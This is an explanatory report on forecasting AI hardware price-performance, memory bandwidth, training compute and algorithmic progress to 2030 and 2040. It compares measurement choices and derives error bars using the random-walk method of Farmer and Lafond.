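# Forecasting AI hardware, storage, processing speed and algorithms to 2030 and 2040

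## What is being forecast, and the units of growth

Forecasts of AI hardware and algorithms estimate how much computing AI developers will be able to buy by some future date, how fast it will run, and how much they will be able to do with it. Most start with a trend. The forecaster fits a growth rate to past figures for something measurable, such as the calculations per second that a dollar buys, and extends it into the future. The forecaster can test the method with a hindcast, which is a forecast made using only data from before some past date and then compared with what happened.

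People make these forecasts because AI systems have tended to improve as developers used more computation to train them. Constantin's *The Transistor Cliff* cites a 2020 OpenAI result that ten times the computation lowers a language model's loss, a measure of its errors in predicting text, by about 11%. She adds that it is hard to say what 11% means in practical ability. A forecast of computing is therefore a forecast of an input to AI, and predicting what AI can do with that input is a separate, less certain step.

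### What an AI chip does

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. It reads and writes text in tokens, which are on average a little shorter than a word. To produce each token, it multiplies its parameters by numbers that represent the text so far, so nearly all the work is multiplying large grids of numbers. This work is measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on numbers with fractional parts, and FLOP/s is how many of these a chip does each second. Training compute is the total FLOP used to train a model. Inference is running the trained model to produce output.

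"How to Think About TPUs," a chapter of Google DeepMind's 2025 textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, describes Google's AI chip, the TPU, as basically a core that specializes in matrix multiplication, attached to a stack of fast memory. NVIDIA's GPUs, the most widely used AI chips, have the same two main parts. The fast memory is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits in stacked layers beside the processor. Its capacity is measured in bytes, and its bandwidth is the amount of data that can move between memory and processor per second. Large models do not fit on one chip, so the speed of the links between chips also matters. On the TPU v5p, a link carries about 1/25 as much data per second as the chip's memory.

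A short calculation shows why these quantities need separate forecasts. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines* splits the time a job takes in two:

arithmetic time = operations needed ÷ FLOP/s

data time = bytes to move ÷ bandwidth

A chip can usually calculate and fetch data at the same time, so a job takes at least as long as the slower of the two. NVIDIA's 2022 H100 chip does about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers and moves 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so it needs about 300 operations for every byte fetched to keep its processor busy. A faster processor alone doesn't speed up a job that does fewer operations per byte.

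Ordinary use of a language model often falls far below 300 operations per byte. In the textbook's example, a model with 200 billion parameters, two bytes each, is spread over 32 TPU v4 chips. Each step of text generation reads all 400 billion bytes, which takes about 10 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one user, at two operations per parameter, takes less than 0.05 milliseconds. Doubling the memory bandwidth would therefore halve the user's wait, but a faster arithmetic rate would not shorten it.

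Manufacturers improve the parts of an AI chip at different rates. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) lists the specifications of successive NVIDIA chips. From the A100 of 2020 to the B200, the arithmetic rate rose about sevenfold, memory bandwidth fourfold and memory capacity 2.4-fold. The H200 had the same arithmetic rate as the H100 and improved only the memory, which was larger and faster.

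### Four things to forecast

Hardware quality is the most familiar target, and forecasters express it per chip, per watt or per dollar. Price-performance is computing performance per dollar of hardware, adjusted for inflation. The size of the gain depends heavily on which measure is used. The B200 does arithmetic seven times as fast as the A100 but draws 2.5 times the power, so the gain per watt is just under threefold. At the rough street prices that Patel and Singh collected, the gain per dollar is between 1.8-fold and 3.6-fold before adjusting for inflation. A FLOP/s figure also means little without the number format, because chips work faster on shorter, less precise numbers. NVIDIA lists its newest chip, Rubin, at 4 quadrillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers and 35 quadrillion on 4-bit ones.

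All of these measures describe one chip, or one dollar's worth of chips. Totals grow much faster because buyers also buy more chips every year. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the combined memory bandwidth of all AI chips shipped has grown 4.0 to 4.5 times a year, far faster than that of any single chip. Confusing the two can make a forecast badly wrong. Constantin, writing when GPT-4 was new, calculated that if the slow growth of memory bandwidth set the pace, training compute could grow at most 3-fold by 2030 and 17-fold by 2040. The trend in AI training at the time pointed to about 631-fold growth by 2030. Actual growth passed the 3-fold limit long ago. Each added chip brings its own memory, so the bandwidth of one chip does not limit a cluster that keeps adding chips.

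Storage covers capacity and bandwidth at several levels. The fastest is memory on the processor itself, which on Google's chips moves data about 22 times faster than HBM but holds very little. HBM comes next, then the host computer's ordinary memory, which a TPU v4 can reach only at close to a hundredth of HBM speed, and finally flash drives and disks. The levels compete for the same factories. TechInsights' *The Critical Role of High-Bandwidth Memory in Next-Gen AI Datacentre Networking* (2026) estimates that HBM takes three to four times as many silicon wafers per bit as DDR5, the standard server memory, so making more of one can reduce the supply of the other.

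Processing speed can mean throughput, the total output per second across all users, or latency, the time one result takes. The 200-billion-parameter model shows how the two can differ. Serving one person, it produces at most about 100 tokens a second, or one every 10 milliseconds. If the operator serves 100 people together, the chips still read the parameters only once per step, and the arithmetic for all 100 fits within the same 10 milliseconds. Throughput rises to about 10,000 tokens a second, but each person's text arrives no sooner. In practice the gain is smaller because the chips must also read a separate store of intermediate results for each conversation.

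The remaining forecasting target is progress in algorithms, which means getting the same result from less compute. "Algorithm" here covers the model's design, how developers train it and, in looser usage, the quality of the training data.

### Effective compute

To add better algorithms to better hardware, forecasters need a common unit. They get one by asking how much computation an improvement saves. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give the exact definition. Suppose an old method reaches some level of performance with compute C. If a new method reaches the same level with C ÷ f, then f is the compute-equivalent gain. Turned round, this gives the quantity that links chips and algorithms to AI progress:

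effective compute = compute-equivalent gain × training compute

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* uses the same formula. Training compute is itself a product, which Constantin breaks into training time, number of processors, peak FLOP/s per processor and utilization (the share of time the processors spend on useful work). For example, 100,000 H100s running for 100 days at 40% utilization perform about 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If methods have become three times as efficient since some reference year, matching that run with the reference year's methods would take about 10²⁷ FLOP, which is the run's effective compute.

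Breaking growth down in terms of money is more convenient for long-range forecasts. *Transformative AI and Compute*, an older analysis, multiplies a developer's expected spending by the computation a dollar buys and by algorithmic progress. Each factor has its own trend and could stop growing for its own reasons.

The formula works well only if f is one fixed number, and often it isn't. Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one, though the models tested were small. A change of method whose gain grows or shrinks with the amount of compute used is called a scale-dependent improvement. A figure for effective compute therefore needs a reference method and a scale, because the measured progress of the same new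 model can range from almost none to enormous depending on the baseline.

### The arithmetic of exponential growth

All these quantities have grown roughly exponentially, by a similar factor each year. Writers state the pace in three ways: as the yearly factor g, as the doubling time, or in orders of magnitude per year, where an order of magnitude is a factor of ten. Growth of 40% a year is a yearly factor of 1.4. The conversions are:

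doubling time in years = ln 2 ÷ ln g

orders of magnitude per year = log₁₀ g

| Yearly factor | Doubling time | Orders of magnitude per year | Growth over 5 years | Growth over 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 2.1 years | 0.15 | 5 | 156 |
| 2 | 1 year | 0.30 | 32 | 33,000 |
| 3 | 7.6 months | 0.48 | 243 | 14 million |
| 5 | 5.2 months | 0.70 | 3,125 | 31 billion |
| 10 | 3.6 months | 1.00 | 100,000 | 10¹⁵ |

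If the starting year is 2025, the last two columns correspond to 2030 and 2040. The top row is close to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Forecasters also use the name loosely for any steady exponential improvement over time. Under a rival rule, Wright's law, unit cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles, so progress depends on production rather than time.

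Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so the yearly growth factors multiply and their orders of magnitude add. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, puts the growth of training compute for leading language models at 5 times a year, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the gain from algorithms at roughly 3 times a year. Together, these give 0.70 + 0.48 = 1.18 orders of magnitude a year, or growth of roughly 15 times a year.

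Errors compound in the same way. If one forecaster thinks price-performance grows 1.4 times a year and another thinks 1.5, past data may not settle which is right. Their forecasts for 2030 differ by a factor of 1.4, which hardly matters for most purposes, but for 2040 they differ by a factor of 2.8. The spread is much wider for algorithms, where the 80% range in *The least understood driver of AI progress* runs from 2 to 50 times a year. Over fifteen years, the low end gives a factor of 33,000 and the high end about 3 × 10²⁵. A range of yearly rates that looks merely wide in 2026 therefore gives almost no information about 2040, and the upper figure should not be read as a prediction.

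### Why 2030 and 2040 are different kinds of date

Companies have already committed to some of the AI infrastructure that will exist in 2030. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build, so any that will open before 2029 must already be under construction. Epoch AI's dashboard shows Meta's Hyperion site reaching the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, more than twice the capacity of the largest site today. Cerebras, which makes very large AI chips, has agreed to supply OpenAI with 750 megawatts of computing capacity through 2028. Large cloud companies have signed long-term commitments for memory. NVIDIA has Rubin in full production and has announced its successor.

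Plans like these can still slip. In July 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that the server rack for NVIDIA's 2027 chips would arrive in 2028, more than twelve months late, according to The News International's *Nvidia's next-generation AI servers reportedly delayed until 2028* (2026). Shilov's *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* (2026) notes that NVIDIA's chief executive replied that the roadmap was intact but did not address the rack. Specifications also change. NVIDIA once gave Rubin's memory bandwidth as up to 22 trillion bytes per second, and its product page now lists 19.2 trillion. Errors of this size are tolerable in a forecast for 2030. If the whole industry fell a year behind a trend of 1.4-fold annual growth, the 2030 figure would be too high by a factor of 1.4.

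No comparable commitments extend to 2040. At the present pace of roughly one chip generation a year, about ten generations will come between 2030 and 2040, and no company has ordered the factories or the power for them. Some current trends cannot last that long. Epoch AI finds that the cost of training a leading model rises 3.5 times a year. At that rate, the cost of a $100 million training run would reach about $53 billion after five years, which the largest companies could conceivably pay, and $14 quadrillion after fifteen, which is more than a hundred times the yearly output of the world economy.

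Some trend has to slow before then, and the date of the slowdown can matter more than the growth rate. Suppose price-performance grows 1.4 times a year until 2032 and then stops. The forecast for 2030 is still a factor of 5, but the forecast for 2040 drops from a factor of 156 to about 11. For this reason, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of AI timelines, which *Transformative AI and Compute* reviews, modeled spending, hardware prices and algorithms as exponential curves that eventually level off.

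Growth could also accelerate if AI systems take over AI research, since better systems may find better algorithms faster, and those would yield better systems again. *The least understood driver of AI progress* treats this feedback loop as plausible but uncertain, partly because improvements that help only at large scale would still have to wait for more chips. Extending today's rate of algorithmic progress to 2040 assumes that the loop doesn't start by then and that present methods keep producing improvements.

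## Choosing a measure: what a dollar of AI chips buys

To convert a budget into computing power, a forecaster needs to know price-performance, or how much computing a dollar buys. Recent estimates of its annual growth range from about 30% to about 70%, largely because analysts measure different things. Projections using the lowest and highest rates differ by a factor of about 4 by 2030 and more than 50 by 2040.

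### Epoch AI's sales-weighted estimate

In 2026 Epoch AI estimated how much performance buyers got for their money in each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025. The study covers 24 chips, mostly from NVIDIA, AMD and Google. For each quarter Q the formula is:

performance per dollar (Q) = Σ (TPPᵢ × unitsᵢ) ÷ Σ (priceᵢ × unitsᵢ)

The sums run over every chip model i, and "units" is the number sold in that quarter. TPP, or total processing performance, is a chip's peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. A chip that does 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second has the same TPP as one that does 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second.

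Dividing total performance by total spending gives an average in which each chip counts in proportion to the money spent on it. In the last quarter of 2025, buyers spent about $60 billion. They spent about $32 billion of this on NVIDIA's GB300, which gives 2.33 times the performance per dollar of an H100 at its 2025 price, and another $15.5 billion on the GB200, which gives 1.76 times. Google's TPU v6e gives 5.88 times, but it accounted for only $1.6 billion, so it has little effect on the average of about 2.3.

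In constant 2025 dollars, the average rose from about 5.6 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second per dollar to about 1.4 × 10¹². An exponential curve fitted to the twelve quarters grows 49% a year, doubling every 1.7 years. Epoch AI calculated a 90% interval of 36% to 66% for the growth rate by bootstrapping, or refitting the curve to many random resamples of the data.

Growth was uneven. Until mid-2024, while most spending went to the H100 and H200, price-performance rose only 6% a year. It then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300. Epoch AI's quarterly figures imply a rise of only 2% or 3% between the last two quarters, so the gain from moving to Blackwell may have been nearly over by the end of 2025. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives growth of about 40% a year. The fitted curve is steeper because the series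 is fairly flat at both ends.

Performance per dollar also grew 49% a year over a longer period, the roughly nine years between NVIDIA's P100, launched in 2016, and the GB300. The GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did at launch, after adjusting for inflation, and performs about 200 times as well, so it provides about 37 times the performance per dollar. The match between the two rates is partly luck, because the result depends on which two chips are compared.

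### From 37% to 49%

Until the new study replaced the figure, Epoch AI's dashboard showed growth of 37% a year. *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year* (Rahman, 2024) gave an older estimate that was lower still.

The rise from 37% to 49% is not evidence that hardware progress sped up, because the method changed in several ways at once. Epoch AI's earlier series plotted leading data-center GPUs by release date, counting each chip once. It priced each GPU at one-eighth of the price of an eight-GPU NVIDIA server, which included a share of the server and its internal links. The new study weights chips by spending and uses the price of the chip alone. It also multiplies operations by bit width instead of taking one number format at a time, starts in 2023 instead of including earlier generations, and uses a different inflation index.

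The revision still makes a large difference to a forecast. From a 2025 base, growth of 37% a year gives about 5 times the performance per dollar by 2030 and 112 times by 2040, while growth of 49% gives about 7 times and 400 times. The interval of 36% to 66% gives 5 to 13 times by 2030 and 100 to 2,000 times by 2040. That range reflects only the scatter of twelve quarters around one curve, and leaves out the uncertainty from the choices discussed below.

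### Peak or achieved performance

All of these estimates use the peak speed on the manufacturer's data sheet, which real jobs don't reach. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) puts typical AI training at 20% to 70% of peak. One reason is that NVIDIA quotes peak speeds at a boosted clock rate, which a chip can hold only briefly before it overheats and slows down.

If chips always reach 40% of peak performance, a forecast based on the peak is 2.5 times too high every year, but its growth rate is still right. The growth rate is wrong only if that share changes. For example, if the share fell from 40% to 30% between 2025 and 2030 while peak performance per dollar grew 49% a year, the performance achieved per dollar would grow only 41% a year.

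Peak arithmetic per dollar overstates progress for jobs limited by memory. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers 102 GPUs released from 2007 to 2025. Their peak 16-bit arithmetic per dollar grew 41% a year, but their memory bandwidth per dollar grew only 8% a year. Timing the same memory-limited job on two generations of chip would show a smaller speedup than the peak figures on the data sheets suggest.

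### Number format

Measuring every chip on 32-bit numbers understates what AI developers have gained, because they have moved to shorter numbers and chip designers have made chips faster at processing them. NVIDIA's H100 is about 15 times as fast on 16-bit numbers as on ordinary 32-bit numbers, and about 30 times as fast on 8-bit numbers. Much of this speedup comes from tensor cores, circuits that specialize in multiplying grids of numbers. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2026) uses 32-bit speeds but warns that real performance may be higher for this reason.

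The choice of number format can reverse a ranking of chips. In Epoch AI's 2023 data, AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX, a consumer graphics card, did the most 32-bit operations per dollar, but on 4-bit numbers NVIDIA's RTX 4090 did about ten times as many operations per dollar.

Switching to each new format as it appears has the opposite bias. It treats one-off gains from shorter number formats as steady growth, but numbers can't keep getting shorter. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026) fits Epoch AI's hardware data both ways. The cost of performance falls 30% a year at 16-bit precision and 41% a year when each new low-precision format counts. The percentage gain in performance per dollar is larger than the percentage fall in cost. A 30% fall means that a dollar buys 43% more (1 ÷ 0.7 = 1.43), and a 41% fall means that it buys 69% more.

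The table extends several of these rates from 2025. "Sparsity" is a feature that doubles a chip's peak speed if at least half of the numbers are zeros arranged in a fixed pattern.

| Measure of performance per dollar | Growth a year | By 2030 | By 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit (Del Sozzo and colleagues) | 31% | 4 times | 59 times |
| 16-bit (Del Sozzo and colleagues) | 41% | 6 times | 170 times |
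| 16-bit with sparsity (Del Sozzo and colleagues) | 50% | 8 times | 425 times |
| 16-bit (*To Store or To Regenerate?*) | 43% | 6 times | 210 times |
| Each new low-precision format (*To Store or To Regenerate?*) | 69% | 14 times | 2,700 times |

An extreme case is "Huang's law," named after NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang. In the 2024 version, NVIDIA reported a thousandfold gain in performance per chip over eight years, or 138% a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that the comparison starts with 16-bit numbers and ends with 4-bit numbers and sparsity. The shorter numbers account for roughly a factor of 4 and sparsity for a factor of 2. Without them, the gain is about 130-fold, or 84% a year, which still includes the gain from introducing tensor cores.

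Multiplying by bit width, as Epoch AI's new study does, removes most of this effect, because halving the length of the numbers usually doubles the speed. NVIDIA's B300 is an exception. It does about 14,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second but only 4,500 trillion 8-bit ones, so its TPP is 56,000 in one format and 36,000 in the other. The US export rules that use TPP take the higher figure. An analyst who does the same gives the chip a score more than 50% higher than its 8-bit score, but only developers who can work in 4 bits get that gain. A sudden jump in a series when a chip with a new format goes on sale is a good reason to check whether the format caused it.

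### Whose price

Epoch AI prices each chip at what its main owner paid. For an NVIDIA chip, this is the sale price, including NVIDIA's profit. Google and Amazon design chips largely for their own data centers and pay only their manufacturing partners, so Epoch AI uses that lower cost for their chips. This makes their performance per dollar look higher than it would be for an outside buyer.

So far the effect on the average is small. The TPU v6e and Amazon's Trainium2 made up about 5% of spending in the last quarter of 2025, and leaving them out lowers that quarter's average by about 6%. But if more spending moved to chips priced this way, measured price-performance would rise without any chip improving. Google has also begun selling its chips to outside customers, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* describes a plan to average in what those customers pay, which would make the same chip appear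 to offer less performance per dollar.

A chip's price also excludes the rest of the machine. Hashrate Index's *Introducing The AI Hardware Price Index* gives a 2026 asking price of $40,555 per GPU for a complete new H100 server, while Epoch AI's 2025 price for the chip alone is $26,000. If servers and networks don't get cheaper as fast as chips do, a chip-only measure overstates what a builder gains. This could matter, because *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the 16-bit performance of leading systems grew 2.5-fold a year while their hardware cost grew 1.9-fold, so performance per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold. That comparison covers earlier years and a single number format, so server costs don't explain the whole gap between 1.3 and 1.49.

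Many developers rent chips, and rents depend on scarcity as well as technology. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported in 2026 that H100 rental prices had risen 40%. A customer paying the higher rate gets 29% less computing per dollar from the same chip. A measure based on rents can therefore show computing per dollar falling during a shortage, even as better chips come onto the market, and it exaggerates progress during a glut. Comparing rents with purchase prices also requires an assumption about profit. Epoch AI's 2023 study assumed that cloud providers kept 40%.

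### Launch dates or sales

A series based on launch dates counts each chip once, however many are sold, so it tends to run ahead of what buyers own. At the end of 2025 the average dollar bought 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second, but the TPU v6e, on sale since 2024, offered 3.6 × 10¹². A launch-date series can also give too much weight to chips that hardly anyone uses. Del Sozzo and colleagues give this as one reason their 16-bit growth rate of 41%, for NVIDIA's data-center GPUs alone, exceeds the 30% that Epoch AI found across about 170 devices. The other reason is that they treat tensor cores and ordinary cores as one continuous series, so the switch to tensor cores counts as progress.

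Launch prices are weak data. NVIDIA rarely publishes them for its top chips, and large customers negotiate their own prices. Del Sozzo and colleagues dropped about a third of their GPUs from the per-dollar analysis because they couldn't find a price.

Weighting by sales solves the problem of obscure chips, but it also lets politics and supply affect the trend. The H20, a cut-down NVIDIA chip for the Chinese market, offers only about a third of the H100's performance per dollar. In early 2025 it accounted for about a tenth of all spending, and without it that quarter's average would have been 9% higher. The United States extended its export controls to the H20 in April 2025, and sales had vanished by the end of the year. The loss of those sales raised the average even though no chip had improved. The sales figures are also estimates, and most of their 90% intervals span about a factor of two.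 Errors in the mix of chips distort the average, though an error that inflates all sales equally cancels out of the formula.

### Start date

A forecast based on Epoch AI's series depends heavily on which years the forecaster picks. If the 6% annual growth of 2023 to mid-2024 continued from 2025 to 2040, the total increase would be a factor of 2.4, compared with about 33,000 at the later rate of doubling every year. Neither is a sensible forecast, since each rate comes from one part of a product cycle. Using the full three years is not much safer, because they contain only one complete change of generation, from Hopper (the H100's family) to Blackwell, and the next may be bigger or smaller.

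Longer series average over more chip generations. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, estimates that performance per dollar has doubled roughly every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, which is 32% a year, or 64-fold over fifteen years. The same overview reports that the H100 of 2022 provides seventeen times the computation per dollar of the P100 of 2016, a gain of 60% a year. Tensor cores were introduced between those two chips, so a comparison that starts just before them shows unusually fast improvement.

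Older chips are harder to compare. When Epoch AI studied 470 GPUs in 2022, it dropped everything before 2006, partly because makers had not published the relevant speeds. In the remaining data, speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years. For the GPUs that AI researchers used, it doubled every 2.07 years, but Epoch AI suspected that laboratories' growing willingness to buy better GPUs explained some of the faster growth.

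The 49% rate is a reasonable starting point for 2030 because it reflects what companies are buying now. For 2040, three years of data are too few to outweigh more than a decade of slower growth. The two rates give a range of about 60-fold to 400-fold by 2040, before considering whether the trend can last.

### Inflation

Ignoring inflation makes progress look slower. Epoch AI's growth rate is 45% a year in current dollars and 49% in constant dollars, because the same sticker price is a smaller real cost in 2025 than in 2023. Extended to 2040, the two rates give increases of about 260-fold and 400-fold. Del Sozzo and colleagues report prices in current dollars, so with inflation of 2.5% a year, their 41% growth rate would be about 44% in constant dollars.

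The choice of index is less obvious. Our World in Data chose US consumer prices after some internal debate, because no index covers AI-specific goods and consumer prices at least reflect what else the money could have bought. Epoch AI's new study also uses consumer prices, while its earlier series used a producer price index for the data industry. An index that tracked the falling cost of computing would be useless here because it would cancel out the improvement the forecaster wants to measure.

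Mixing the two kinds of dollar is a worse error. If a forecaster multiplies a budget in 2040 dollars by price-performance in 2025 dollars, and inflation is 3% a year, the resulting estimate of computing will be 56% too high.

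## Extrapolating a trend and putting error bars on it

Epoch AI's growth interval implies growth of 100 to 2,000 times by 2040. That range is too narrow for a forecast because it leaves out events that could disturb the trend over the next fifteen years, such as a delayed factory or an unusually good chip design. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) provides the best-tested way to allow for such surprises. For AI chips, its method gives a 90% range of about 9 to 19,000 times by 2040, with a median of about 400.

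### Trend lines and random walks

The usual way to extend an exponential trend is to plot logarithms against time and fit a straight line:

yₜ = y₀ + μt + eₜ

Here y is the logarithm of price-performance, μ is its average yearly change, called the drift, and e is one year's distance from the line. The distance in one year doesn't affect the distance in the next, so if a shortage halves what a dollar buys in 2026, a forecaster who trusts the line expects a full recovery in 2027.

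Farmer and Lafond use a random walk with drift instead:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Each year now starts from where the previous one ended, so the shock n is permanent. After the same shortage, the forecaster expects a dollar to buy half as much in both 2027 and 2040 as it otherwise would have. Because shocks accumulate, the possible outcomes spread further apart every year, even if the forecaster knows the drift exactly. With a fitted line, the scatter is no wider in 2040 than in 2026, and the errors grow only if the slope is wrong.

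The two models also start their forecasts from different points. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, fitted a line to the cost of solar electricity up to 2009. By then costs had been rising for several years and the line ran well below the latest figure, so their forecast began with a sharp drop in the first year. A random-walk forecast would have started from the latest figure.

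Most records of technology costs are too short to formally test which model is right. Farmer and Lafond prefer the random walk because its forecasts were more accurate on average, especially over short periods.

### The forecast and its error

The point forecast adds τ years of drift to the latest value:

forecast = latest y + τ × estimated drift

estimated drift = (latest y − y from m years earlier) ÷ m

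The estimate uses only the first and last values, because everything between them cancels out. An odd price at either end can therefore distort the forecast. The years in between matter for the volatility K, which is the standard deviation of the yearly changes. Two formulas then give the typical size of the error in y:

A = τ + τ²/m

typical error = K√A

The τ term in A accounts for future shocks. If the shocks are independent, their variances add, so ten years of shocks have ten times the variance of one year. The τ²/m term accounts for uncertainty about the true drift. The forecaster estimates the drift by averaging m noisy yearly changes, and this average has a variance of K²/m. Any error in the estimate recurs in each of the τ years forecast, which multiplies that variance by τ².

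Future shocks and uncertainty about the drift contribute equally when the forecast reaches as far ahead as the data go back. With nine years of data, future shocks contribute more to a five-year forecast (5 against 2.8). Uncertainty about the drift contributes more to a fifteen-year forecast (25 against 15), so a longer record would help the forecast for 2040 most.

Because K is also an estimate, the actual error divided by K√A follows a Student t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom, a bell curve with fatter tails than the normal distribution. With nine yearly changes, 90% of errors should fall within 1.86 × K√A of the forecast. If K were known exactly, the multiplier would be 1.64.

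### Testing the method on 53 technologies

Dividing errors by K√A puts every technology on the same scale, so hindcasts of beer, polystyrene and transistors can all test the same formula. Farmer and Lafond started with cost records for 66 technologies, mostly from a database at the Santa Fe Institute. They dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including crude oil and nuclear electricity. For each of the remaining 53, they used every possible past date as a starting point, estimated drift and volatility from the previous five yearly changes, and forecast the cost in every later year on record, up to 20 years ahead. This produced 6,391 forecasts.

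The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as A predicts, but the average squared error was about twice what the basic formula implies. Farmer and Lafond trace the excess to shocks that carry over from one year to the next, and correcting for these makes the predicted errors match the observed ones. Forecasts up to 11 years ahead showed no significant bias, but beyond that, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast. Errors also shrank as the number of yearly changes used for each forecast rose from 4 to 16, which supports using a long chip series when a comparable one exists.

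The test is weaker than the number of forecasts suggests. Forecasts from neighboring years share most of their data, so their errors are correlated, and Farmer and Lafond had to simulate thousands of artificial datasets to judge statistical significance. Only 14 of the 53 series cover the 21 years needed for even one hindcast 15 years ahead, and only two of those 14, transistors and DRAM memory chips, are computer hardware. The method is therefore much better tested for forecasts as far ahead as 2030 than for forecasts as far ahead as 2040.

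One result matters a great deal for chips: technologies that improve faster are also more volatile. A straight line through the 53 technologies gives:

K = 0.02 + 0.76 × yearly log improvement

Solar modules improved by about 0.10 a year with a volatility of 0.15, and DRAM improved by 0.45 with a volatility of 0.38. Farmer and Lafond knew of no reason to expect faster improvement to come with higher volatility. They suggest that investors may be trading risk against return, or that fast improvement amplifies fluctuations. In either case, a fast trend should have wider error bars than a slow one.

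### Does production predict better than time?

A random walk with drift is a form of Moore's law, because it ties progress to the calendar. Wright's law ties progress to cumulative production. Nagy and colleagues compared six such rules by hindcasting the costs of 62 technologies. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A rule that used only annual production did worse over short periods. A rule that combined Wright's and Moore's laws fitted past data well but forecast so erratically that they left it out of the final ranking. The choice among the remaining rules mattered little, since the differences between technologies were about ten times as large as the differences between rules.

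Wright's and Moore's laws give similar forecasts because production usually grows exponentially. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) covers 51 technologies, including transistors. The logarithm of transistor cost fell by 0.498 a year while the logarithm of cumulative production rose by 0.582. The ratio implies that cost falls by 0.856% for each 1% increase in cumulative production, close to the 0.849% found by fitting Wright's law directly. When both quantities follow steady trends, the data can't show whether production or the passage of time lowered the cost.

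Moore's law and Wright's law give similar forecasts even when production is erratic. Cumulative production is a running total, so a good or bad year barely changes its path, and it tracks time closely. In the hindcasts by Lafond and colleagues, the two laws' forecasts usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts. Wright's law did slightly better at the longest distances, but it had an advantage because the hindcasts used the true later production figures, which a real forecaster would have to predict. For a forecast that assumes business as usual, Moore's law is simpler and almost as accurate.

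### The ranges for AI chips

The starting figure is the 37-fold gain in performance per dollar from NVIDIA's P100 in 2016 to its GB300 in 2025. The GB300 is a fair starting point for a forecast because the average dollar spent at the end of 2025 bought about as much performance as a dollar spent on that chip. The method normally applies to unit costs, but performance per dollar is the inverse of cost per unit of performance, so only the sign of the drift changes.

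The drift is (ln 37) ÷ 9, or 0.40 a year. Two chips give no yearly changes from which to estimate the volatility, K, so it has to come from the line through the other technologies: 0.02 + 0.76 × 0.40, or about 0.325. Epoch AI's sales data offer a rough check. Performance per dollar was 23% higher for chips bought in 2024 than for those bought in 2023, and another 91% higher for chips bought in 2025. In logarithms these changes are 0.21 and 0.65, with a standard deviation of 0.31. Two changes are far too few for a reliable estimate, but they don't contradict 0.325.

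For 2030, τ is 5:

A = 5 + 25/9 = 7.8

K√A = 0.325 × 2.79 = 0.91

median = e^(5 × 0.401) = 7.4 times

90% range = e^(2.01 ± 1.86 × 0.91) = 1.4 to 40 times

For 2040, τ is 15:

A = 15 + 225/9 = 40

K√A = 0.325 × 6.32 = 2.05

median = e^(15 × 0.401) = about 410 times

90% range = e^(6.02 ± 1.86 × 2.05) = about 9 to 19,000 times

A job that needed $1 million of chips in 2025 would need about $135,000 of chips in 2030 at the median, with a 90% range of $25,000 to $730,000. In 2040, the median would be about $2,400, with a 90% range of $53 to $111,000.

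The range of multiples widens with time, but the range of average growth rates narrows because fast and slow years partly cancel over a longer period. The 2030 figures correspond to average growth of 7% to 109% a year, and the 2040 figures to 16% to 93%.

If the logarithmic errors were normal, the average of all the possible outcomes for 2040 would be about 3,400 times, far above the median, because a few enormous gains would pull it up. A forecaster who multiplies chips by spending and algorithms should therefore carry the whole distribution through the calculation instead of using one number from it. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (2022) does this for energy, tracing uncertainty in the cost of each technology through to the cost of a whole energy system.

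### Shocks that carry over

The calculation so far treats each year's shock as independent. In practice, a good year for a technology tends to precede another good year, so the shocks cancel less often. Farmer and Lafond model this by carrying a fraction θ of each year's surprise into the next. The error scale A then becomes:

[−2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²) × A] ÷ (1 + θ²)

For long forecasts from long records, Lafond and colleagues give a simpler approximation, which multiplies A by (1 + θ)² ÷ (1 + θ²).

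The right value of θ is uncertain. Averaging estimates from individual technologies gives 0.25, but Farmer and Lafond needed 0.63 to reproduce the errors in their hindcasts. At 0.63, the error scale for chips rises from 7.8 to 13 in the 2030 forecast and from 40 to 71 in the 2040 forecast. These figures are approximate because the formula is less exact for short records.

The table shows how this and other choices affect the forecast, with 90% ranges in parentheses.

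| Assumptions | Gain by 2030 | Gain by 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic calculation | 7 (1.4 to 40) | 410 (9 to 19,000) |
| θ = 0.25 | 7 (1.0 to 53) | 410 (4 to 38,000) |
| θ = 0.63 | 7 (0.8 to 66) | 410 (2.5 to 67,000) |
| Lower volatility, K = 0.26 | 7 (1.9 to 29) | 410 (19 to 9,000) |
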